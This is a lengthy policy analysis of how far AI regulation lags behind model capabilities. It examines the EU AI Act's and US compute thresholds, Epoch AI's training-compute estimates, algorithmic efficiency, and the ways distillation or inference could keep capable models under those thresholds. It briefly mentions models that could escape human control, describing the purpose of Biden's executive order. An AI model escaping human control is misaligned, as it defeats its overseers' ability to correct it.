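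*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) equates one model generation with about 12 points, the average gain across four pairs of related models. On that basis, a third of a generation passed between GPT-4 and the Act's entry into force, about one and a half in the next year, and one and a quarter in the year after, or about three in total. But the gains range from 9.9 points, between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 16.3, between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. The total could therefore be from just over two generations to nearly four. Points are a safer measure because they don't depend on deciding where a generation ends.

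### How far behind is academic research?

Gringras and Salahshoor needed this measure to study a different delay. Researchers often test a language model that newer ones have already surpassed, and then write about what "AI" can do. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, for papers published between January 2022 and 1 April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 candidates. They then used a language model to select, from the titles and abstracts, 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task, for example in medicine, law, coding or education.

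For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the best model it had tested and compared it with the best model available to the public at the time:

gap = record ECI on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

They chose the ECI over months because models released on the same day can differ greatly. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, came out together but are almost seven points apart in the September table.

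The median gap across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated was 10.45 points, a little less than one model generation as the study defines it. The gap was widening by 4.07 points a year.

The 10.45-point figure depends heavily on guesses about dates. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers available in full text stated when the tests took place. For the rest, the study assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those 746 may not be typical, since researchers who record their test dates may also take more care to use a recent model. Still, the true median could be well below 10. Many papers also named the model only as "ChatGPT", which the study counted as an early version of GPT-3.5. When it chose the version by date instead,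 the median fell to 9.01.

The gap can widen even if researchers haven't become slower. Suppose they always test models nine months behind the frontier. If the record rises by 6 points a year, they are 4.5 points behind, and if it rises by 14 points a year, they are 10.5 points behind. This is also why the AI Act fell so much further behind in its second year of waiting than in its first months. Slower research may also be part of the explanation, at least in medicine. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a study of 11,628 medical records by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, which found that the time from a model's release to a paper's publication was growing too.

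The study is a useful precedent because the same subtraction works for laws. The lag in capability is the record score on the date of the response minus the score of the model whose release began the measured period. The study also shows that a measurement in points depends on accurate dates. These are easier to find for laws, since governments publish the date of almost every step.

Officials who rely on published research learn about older models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. An official who read in 2026 that "AI" failed at some task might not realise that the researchers had used a cheap model from 2024, and might see no need for a rule. The study doesn't show that this has happened, or that a better model would have changed any paper's result.

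### What later models inherit

The measurements so far start from the release of GPT-4. They could also start from each model's own release, as in the table, which covers five OpenAI models. For models released before the Act's duties applied, the table uses the Act's later deadline of August 2027.

| Model | Release | Days until its own duties began or will begin | Days until the Commission gained enforcement powers |
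|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,602 | 1,237 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 1,054 | 689 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 783 | 418 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | −5 | 360 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | −397 | −32 |

The lag in the last column falls from 1,237 days to minus 32 because every release is measured against the same date, the day the Commission gained its powers. Each day later that a model comes out takes one day off its lag. GPT-6 Astra came out 1,269 days after GPT-4, so its lag is 1,269 days shorter. The fall therefore doesn't show that Europe is catching up, since the column would look the same if the EU had stopped making AI policy in May 2024.

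Once a rule exists, it also applies to later models, which is one reason to accept a slow first law. Duties applied to GPT-6 Astra from the day of its release, and the Commission did not have to do anything new. But the lag for these later models does not measure how fast legislators work. To find out whether legislators have become faster, we would have to compare their responses to problems that existing rules did not cover. A negative lag also does not mean that the drafters foresaw the model or that their rules suit it.

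The previous column jumps between o3-pro and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out 58 days after o3-pro and scored 2.5 points more. It had duties immediately, while o3-pro has 783 days from its release to comply. Lawmakers have good reason to give existing products more time, because a company can't go back and document decisions it made years ago. But a developer who expected to finish a model in August 2025 had an incentive to release it in July.

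Lags can also grow from one model to the next if a government withdraws a rule. The reporting duties in President Biden's executive order had been in force for 228 days when o1-preview came out, so that model has a lag of −228 days. GPT-5 came out after President Trump had revoked the order, so the wait for new federal reporting duties of this kind had started again.

### Models that retire before their duties begin

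A company may withdraw a model before the rules apply to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT three months before the AI Act's duties began to apply to new models, but told users that it would remain available through the API, which programmers use to build a model into their own software. Under the Act, offering a model through an API counts as placing it on the market, so GPT-4 was probably still on the European market when the duties began to apply.

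If OpenAI no longer offers GPT-4 by August 2027, the duties will never take effect for that model, and its lag of 1,602 days will not end in a response. A study that follows individual models should record this as a separate outcome, as with a vetoed bill.

It may become common for models to be retired before a rule applies to them, because they stay on the market for a short time compared with how long laws last. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027, one year after its release, according to TecAdmin. A model guaranteed for one year could have been released just after the AI Act entered into force and retired before any duty applied.

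Developers can't retire downloadable models in the same way. DeepSeek released an updated version of its reasoning model R1 in May 2025, and anyone with a copy can still run it, whatever DeepSeek now offers on its website. People will still be using models like this one when the August 2027 deadline arrives, more than two years after their release.

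## What did 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP single out when they were chosen, and what do they single out now?

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The AI Act, on which negotiators agreed 40 days later, set its threshold at 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the best model on sale at the time. The EU's threshold was therefore about half of GPT-4's total and covered that model, whereas the order's was almost five times the total and covered only models that nobody had released yet.

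### Why officials chose these figures

Biden's order dealt with what it called dual-use foundation models, which are large general models that could, for example, escape human control, carry out powerful cyberattacks or help amateurs make biological weapons. The order used 10^26 FLOP as an interim threshold until the Commerce Department defined which models companies had to report. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

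The order gives no reason for either number. According to a White House fact sheet, the duty was meant to make sure that AI systems were safe before companies released them. A threshold above every existing model suits that purpose, because the government would hear about the next generation while companies were still training it.

The Commission was more direct about its figure, writing in questions and answers from December 2023 that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The EU AI Act also points to a threshold of about that size, since Recital 111 describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. A threshold above GPT-4's training compute would have excluded the model that set that standard.

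The two figures also have different legal effects. Under the order, whether a company had to report depended on the number alone. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25, or of learning that it will, but can then argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

State legislators kept the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which appears in both of Wiener's California bills and in New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 uses it to define a frontier model. Anyone who develops one must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The threshold had covered only future models when Washington chose it, but models above it were already on the market by the time Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

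### When did a model reach 10^26?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. At that rate, the time needed to get from GPT-4 to the American threshold is:

years = log(10^26 ÷ (2.1 × 10^25)) ÷ log(5) ≈ 0.97

That is 354 days, which gives a date in early March 2024. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year, which would put the date between late January and late April. On this trend, a model would have passed the threshold three to six months after Biden's signature. In April 2024, Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, assumed slower growth of four times a year and still expected the top models to pass 10^26 before the end of the year.

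No publicly known model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP when President Biden's executive order set that threshold. The first to do so in Epoch's data is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It came out on 17 February 2025, 706 days after GPT-4 and four weeks after President Trump revoked the order.

Training compute grew about as fast as expected. Growth of five times a year from GPT-4 gives 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP by the date of Grok 3's release, almost exactly Epoch's estimate for the model. Grok 3 crossed the 10^26 threshold eleven months later than this trend implies because the largest training runs grow in jumps. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, in December 2023, and no model in Epoch's list has a higher estimate until Grok 3, which used nine times as much.

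In the meantime, some people in the industry doubted that larger runs were worth the money. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from late 2024 that companies were getting too little from scaling up pre-training, and widespread disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch roughly estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it above the European threshold and below the American one.

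The order may have affected companies even though no released model was above 10^26. Its reporting duty covered training that a company was planning or already carrying out, including how it would protect the model from theft. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed. Musk announced in early January 2025, while the order was still in force, that xAI had finished pre-training Grok 3. If xAI expected the model to pass 10^26, it had to report the training run. The government did not publish such reports, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI filed one.

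Grok 3 was therefore subject to federal requirements during its training but not on the day of its release. A study that compared only release dates with the order's dates would find that the order never applied to a model above its threshold, and would miss the year when it could have applied to models in development.

### How many models are above each threshold?

Epoch lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the latest from May 2025. The counts below group them by date of release or first announcement.

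| Date | Models at or above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 October 2023, Biden's order | 1 | 0 |
| 9 December 2023, agreement on the AI Act | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 21 | 0 |
| End of May 2025 | 33 | 2 |

When negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP singled out GPT-4, its successor GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection-2, a model from the American start-up Inflection. By the time the Act's duties applied in August 2025, at least eight times as many models exceeded it, including models from Huawei, the oil company Saudi Aramco and the French company Mistral AI. Some of these had only just passed the threshold, while the largest known training run had used more than 40 times that amount of compute.

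The number of models with duties under the Act may not be 33. The Act's presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, according to Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Epoch lists two of the 33, both from Inflection, at exactly 1.0 × 10^25. Meta was still training another, Llama 4 Behemoth, when Epoch added it, and some of the Chinese and Saudi models may never have been on sale in the EU. The number could also be higher, because Epoch found 22 other models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

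The list also predates Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch. Adding it brings the count to at least 34 models above the European threshold and probably three above the American one. The true numbers in December 2026 are almost certainly much higher, because developers have since released many large models without disclosing how much compute they used.

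In spring 2026, people quoted two conflicting counts of models above 10^25 FLOP and attributed both to Epoch. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), a post on a technology vendor's blog, reported that the count had jumped from 12 on 20 April to more than 30 on 2 May, but it had no working link to a source for either number. Epoch's list rules out such a jump because it includes 33 models dated May 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also gives a count of over 30. The 33 models come from 12 developers, so somebody may have mistaken the number of developers for the number of models.

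The same post put the growth of frontier training compute since 2023 at about 44-fold a year. That can't be right either, because three years of such growth from GPT-4 would give a training run of almost 2 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 3,000 times the largest one known. Epoch AI recommends an estimate of four- to fivefold a year, so the 44 may be a misprint for 4.4.

How far the frontier has moved past the two thresholds depends on whether we measure it by known models or by the trend in training compute. Grok 4 is still the largest known training run in an Epoch summary that also lists data from July 2026. It used 50 times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and five times the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In 2023, the American threshold was about five times GPT-4's training compute. If compute had kept growing fivefold every year from GPT-4, the largest run would have reached about 8 × 10^27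 FLOP by early December 2026, or about 800 times the European threshold and 80 times the American one.

Other fixed thresholds have also come to cover many more models. Rahman and colleagues counted models above 10^23 FLOP. Two game-playing models from DeepMind were the first to pass that level, in 2017. Developers published 21 such models in 2022 and 42 in 2023, and by May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324. After one company shows that training at a certain scale is possible, others follow as chips get cheaper and budgets grow.

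### How good are the estimates?

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most of these numbers are estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. The best one counts the operations from the size of the model and of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. About two of these are used to make the model's prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta disclosed that its model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and that it trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25.

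OpenAI has disclosed neither number for GPT-4, so Epoch estimates the training compute from the hardware. Unconfirmed reports from 2023 said that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of their full speed. At 34 per cent of their full speed of 312 trillion operations per second each, 25,000 chips would perform 2.2 × 10^25 operations in 95 days, which is close to Epoch's estimate. This result depends on the accuracy of the reports.

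The claim that the EU set its threshold just below GPT-4's training compute and the United States set one just above it rests on second-hand information about a single training run. Epoch's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a category with a 90 per cent interval of a factor of 31 in each direction. Applied to GPT-4, that interval runs from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes both thresholds. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, because the interval describes a whole category and the reports about GPT-4 were unusually detailed. Epoch's list of large models gives GPT-4 the better rating of "low-precision".

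Grok 3 is more clearly above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch rates its estimate as high-precision, based on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. Even if the estimate were three times too high, the model would still be above 10^26. Claude Opus 4, the other model above the American threshold in the table, is a much less certain case. Epoch lists it at 1.5 × 10^26 but thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

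When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of the model in question. To check the method, Epoch hid the true compute of several known models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, as happened with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. Its true compute was 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above it.

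Compute estimates based on benchmarks are also somewhat circular for this purpose, because researchers have to test a model's capabilities before they can estimate its compute. Epoch warns against using such estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores.

Epoch rates its compute estimates as high-precision for nine of the 33 models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten. Eight of the speculative ones have no figure. Epoch included OpenAI's o1, for example, because the company had enough chips and had probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. The counts are therefore good evidence that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew from a handful to dozens, but not that it was exactly 33.

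A developer that keeps proper records knows its own total and doesn't need these methods. The uncertainty matters more to a regulator that suspects a company of failing to notify it, and to anyone forecasting how many models a threshold will cover.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published such a forecast in April 2025. They projected how much compute would go into training each year, and used past data to estimate how developers would divide it between very large models and smaller ones. From this they calculated how many models of each size there would be. Their inputs were uncertain, so they reported a range as well as a median.

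| Threshold | Median number of models by the end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45–148 |

In the forecast, each year adds more models than the year before. By its median estimate, almost half of the models above the European threshold in 2028 would also be above the American one, compared with two out of 33 in May 2025.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar approach a month later and projected faster growth. It estimates the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance and training time, then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below it as in the past. Its median projection is about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. It reaches Kumar and Manning's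 figure for the end of 2028 about a year earlier, even though it counts only notable models, such as those that set a record or attract many users, which should if anything make its count lower.

Both forecasts are very uncertain. Epoch's scenarios for the start of 2027 range from 10 to 80 models above 10^26 FLOP, depending mostly on how many companies keep up with the leader. The forecasts also can't be checked properly, because so few developers disclose their compute. Epoch's public data list only three models above 10^26, which could mean that growth has been slower than its median forecast or that companies have stopped disclosing their compute.

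Both forecasts also count training runs, not products. Epoch treats DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted every substantially changed version separately would have more models to supervise than either forecast suggests.

Even the low end of Kumar and Manning's interval would be a lot of work for the AI Office. Touzet estimates that about 35 people worked on enforcement in 2026. With the same staff at the end of 2028, each person would be responsible for about three models at the low end, five at the median and nine at the high end. Some of those models would be off the market by then, and models from the same company could share much of their paperwork, but the threshold would no longer cover only a few exceptional models.

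### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Kumar and Manning also looked at thresholds defined relative to the largest training run so far. One version covers every new model that uses at least a tenth as much compute as that run:

threshold = largest training run to date ÷ 10

When GPT-4 was the largest known model, this threshold would have been 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have raised it to 5 × 10^24 and Grok 3 to 4.6 × 10^25. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any growth in the yearly number.

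A steady number of models makes a regulator's budget much easier to plan. It also fits the recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a particular level of capability. Epoch already defines frontier models this way in its database, as those that were among the top ten by training compute when they were released. The AI Act also defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, although the compute threshold it uses as a proxy for them is fixed.

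The number of models might be less steady than the forecast suggests. Epoch applied the same cut-off of a tenth of the largest run to notable models and found a historical median of only three a year. Its projections for 2030 range from three to 56, depending on the scenario.

A larger objection is that one company's decision to train a larger model would change the duties of all the others. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its best model at the time, a week after Grok 3. Epoch estimates its compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have been far above the relative threshold before Grok 3 and below it afterwards, even though the model would have been no safer. Similarly, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2025 could still do so in 2028, even if the largest training runs by then used far more compute. A relative threshold is suited to finding models with new and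 poorly understood capabilities, but it is bad for tracking known dangers.

A relative threshold would also be harder to obey. A developer can work out before training whether a fixed threshold will give it extra duties, but to do the same for a relative one, it would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they keep secret. The regulator would have to collect those figures in confidence and publish an updated threshold from time to time. If it had to rely on outside estimates instead, an error in the figure for the largest run would shift the threshold for every other developer by the same factor.

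## How did efficiency gains and reasoning models change what a threshold catches?

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time in two ways. Training runs grow, so more ordinary models exceed it, as dozens already do in the EU. Developers also learn to get more capability from the same compute, so increasingly capable models can stay below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models but miss more of the capable ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

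How much the missed models matter depends on whether officials want to track known dangers or find the best models of the day. A new model as good as GPT-4 could still be dangerous in 2026, but it would be far from the best. The European Commission reads the AI Act as aiming at the best models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the bar for "high-impact capabilities" should rise as the best models improve. By that standard, the EU's threshold misses something important only when a model below it can match the best models.

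### How quickly the required compute falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability. If g is that factor for one year, then:

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ g^t

GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If training methods become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), the compute needed to match it falls to 10^25 FLOP in log(2) ÷ log(3) ≈ 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. Counting from GPT-4's release, that is about the end of October 2023, almost six weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was low enough to cover GPT-4, but by the time of the agreement it might already have missed a new model of the same quality.

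By 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, 3.39 years had passed since GPT-4's release:

2 × 10^25 ÷ 3^3.39 ≈ 5 × 10^23

That is a twentieth of the EU's threshold, and 1,000 A100 chips at full speed could do that much computation in less than three weeks. If g is 6, the requirement falls to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. A developer might then assume that none of the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, although the Commission makes an exception for smaller models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

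By the same formula, with g at 3, a model trained right at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in August 2026 is as capable as one that would have needed 4 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of March 2023, or about 20 times GPT-4's total. But if the largest training runs have kept growing about fivefold a year, that model is much further behind the leading models than a model at the threshold was in 2023.

### How large is the yearly gain?

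The usual starting point is a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and produced estimates that were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

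The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a post on 24 December 2025 estimating how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each capability level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the post fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is about 60-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

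These figures describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match another developer's earlier results falls. That is the right quantity for judging a threshold, because the worry is that someone will reproduce last year's best model with far less compute. But the figures overstate how fast the leaders improve their own methods, since followers can copy published techniques and train on a better model's outputs. Reasoning models may also inflate the figures, because a recent model may match an older one with little training compute partly by using more compute on every answer. Some of the apparent saving is then compute moved from the developer's training to the user's queries.

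Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The author warns that the guess might change from day to day. The table applies the main estimates to GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly factor g | Where it comes from | Months until 10^25 was enough | FLOP needed on 2 August 2026 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 12.0 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
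| 3 | Historical estimate for 2012–2023 | 7.6 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| 6 | High end of the range in Bengio and colleagues | 4.6 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.6 | 8.2 × 10^21 |
| 60 | MIRI's weighted average | 2.0 | 1.9 × 10^19 |

The bottom row is hard to believe. A single A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^19 operations in about 17 hours, which is very unlikely to be enough to train a model as good as GPT-4. MIRI doesn't claim that it is. Its estimate comes from particular capability levels over about two years, and the rate may not hold at another level for three and a half years.

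The other rows still lead to very different policies. One A100 performs about 10^22 operations in a year. If g is 10, a single chip could already train a model of GPT-4's quality in under a year, and if g is 3, that would become possible in about 2030. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates from 3 to 60, if progress continues, governments would first have to lower their thresholds for the large computing clusters they monitor. Later, developers could train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. Governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

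### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers have little data for such estimates. They need each model's release date, its training compute and a measure of its capability, but companies often keep the compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones. Some of the fitted lines therefore run through only a handful of models. Epoch AI has seen this approach produce a yearly factor of 30,000, which it treats as an obvious outlier.

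Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the data at once, and their results depend on the model's assumptions. Epoch's author assumed in an earlier paper that every company's methods are equally good at any given time. This is false, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Most estimates also don't properly capture post-training improvements, and developers who train specifically for popular benchmarks make progress look faster than it is.

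It is also unclear what the gains consist of. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. At a factor of 10 a year, methods would have become a million times more efficient over that period, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch's author thinks better data explains much of the difference. Developers now filter their training text heavily, add artificial examples aimed at the skills they want, and use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took about 3 per cent of the compute.

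*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers another explanation, that some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from all the innovations studied, or only 2.23-fold a year. Most of the gain comes from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and data.

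If this is right, the formula above is too simple, because it uses the same g for training runs of every size. Much of the measured progress would then have come from companies using more compute, which let them benefit from methods they already had. Someone with a small cluster would gain much less, so capable models would fall below a threshold more slowly than the headline rates suggest. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results at 10^23 means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. The paper also leaves out better data and post-training, which may be the main sources of recent progress. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

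A threefold efficiency gain each year is a reasonable, cautious assumption for policy. It is close to the historical estimate and towards the low end of recent ones. Even at that rate, a model as capable as GPT-4 could be trained with less compute than the EU's threshold before negotiators had agreed on the number.

### DeepSeek-V3, R1 and GPT-5

DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest real case, because DeepSeek published the numbers needed to calculate its training compute. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

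6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold and about a sixth of GPT-4's total. With g at 3, the formula predicts that a model as good as GPT-4 would have needed 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP on the day DeepSeek released V3. DeepSeek used slightly more, but V3 also did better than the original GPT-4 on standard benchmarks. The case therefore fits a g of about 3 or somewhat higher, though this rests on one model and a rough figure for GPT-4.

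DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is a more serious test of the threshold. DeepSeek built it from V3, released it in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1. If post-training took about 20 per cent of the total compute, as the estimate cited by Erben and colleagues suggests, R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the threshold even though the model was close to the best in the world. The EU's extra duties would then apply to R1 only if the Commission specifically decided they should. Developers of free and open-source models below the threshold can also be exempt from giving the AI Office technical documentation, but developers of top-tier models cannot.

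GPT-5 shows the same problem with the American threshold. OpenAI released it 161 days after GPT-4.5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 equals about a year of normal frontier progress. Yet Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because extra post-training of a smaller model gave better results than another huge pre-training run.

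Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5 would be below 10^26. GPT-5 led the Epoch Capabilities Index when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If Epoch is right, the best publicly available model was not a "frontier model" under California's new law. SB 53 already counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, so a different way of counting would not have changed this. The EU's threshold would have covered GPT-5 if OpenAI used at least about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute to train it. The figures for both OpenAI models are outside estimates, so GPT-5 is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's models.

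### Which compute counts as training?

The EU's total includes compute used in the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the compute the model later uses to answer customers. The European Commission set out the details in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Its general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, especially compute that directly contributes to changes in its parameters. The annex on counting doesn't name reinforcement learning, but the rule clearly covers it.

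| Counts towards the 10^25 FLOP | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Tests of the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Training a separate model that scores this one's answers during reinforcement learning |
| Generating private artificial data, including discarded samples | Generating artificial data that is publicly accessible |
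| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model from which the developer distils this one |
| | Exploratory research and failed data experiments |

The rule on discarded samples matters a great deal for reasoning models. If a developer generates 100 synthetic solutions and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. Otherwise, a developer could use most of its compute to generate and filter solutions, but report only the compute for a small final training run.

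Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, never sells it, and distils it into a smaller one using 3 per cent as much compute, the share in the DistilBERT case. The smaller model's total is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP plus the compute for generating any private training data, so it could stay below the EU's threshold even though its abilities come from a model trained with ten times the threshold. The Commission might reply that the larger model is also on the market, because it takes that view of models used internally for processes essential to a product. It is debatable whether training another model counts as such a process.

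The Commission treats everything a company does to its own model after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer can't restart the compute count by renaming an updated version, and if a model starts below the threshold, its developer has to keep checking whether later training takes the total above it. Compute estimates have to be accurate to within 30 per cent, so a company could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure is slightly above 10^25.

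The rules are more lenient when another company modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional circumstances, when its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the top tier.

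If post-training took 20 per cent of R1's total compute, it took about 25 per cent as much as V3's original training, which is below one third. If another company had turned V3 into R1, it would therefore have created one of the world's best reasoning models without becoming its provider under the one-third test. But the test is only an indication of a significant change, so the Commission could still decide that the company had made one. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

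### Can inference lift a model above a threshold?

The compute that a model uses after release could make the whole count misleading. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, makes this argument with a rule of thumb for combining the two kinds of compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Earlier research suggested that ten times as much inference often improves results as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), this gives inference a weight between 0.5 and 1 relative to pre-training. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses 0.7.

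In Ord's example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, and users then run it with 10,000 times the normal amount of inference (four orders of magnitude more). The model might then perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The rule of thumb gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds up. The law would still count only the 10^24 FLOP used in training, a tenth of the EU's threshold, even though the model performed like one above the American threshold.

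These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured a model making that jump. The result also depends heavily on the weight. With a weight of 0.5, the model would perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, and with a weight of 1, like one trained with 10^28. But a model near the threshold needs much less extra inference. By the same rule, R1 would need less than four times its normal inference to perform like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

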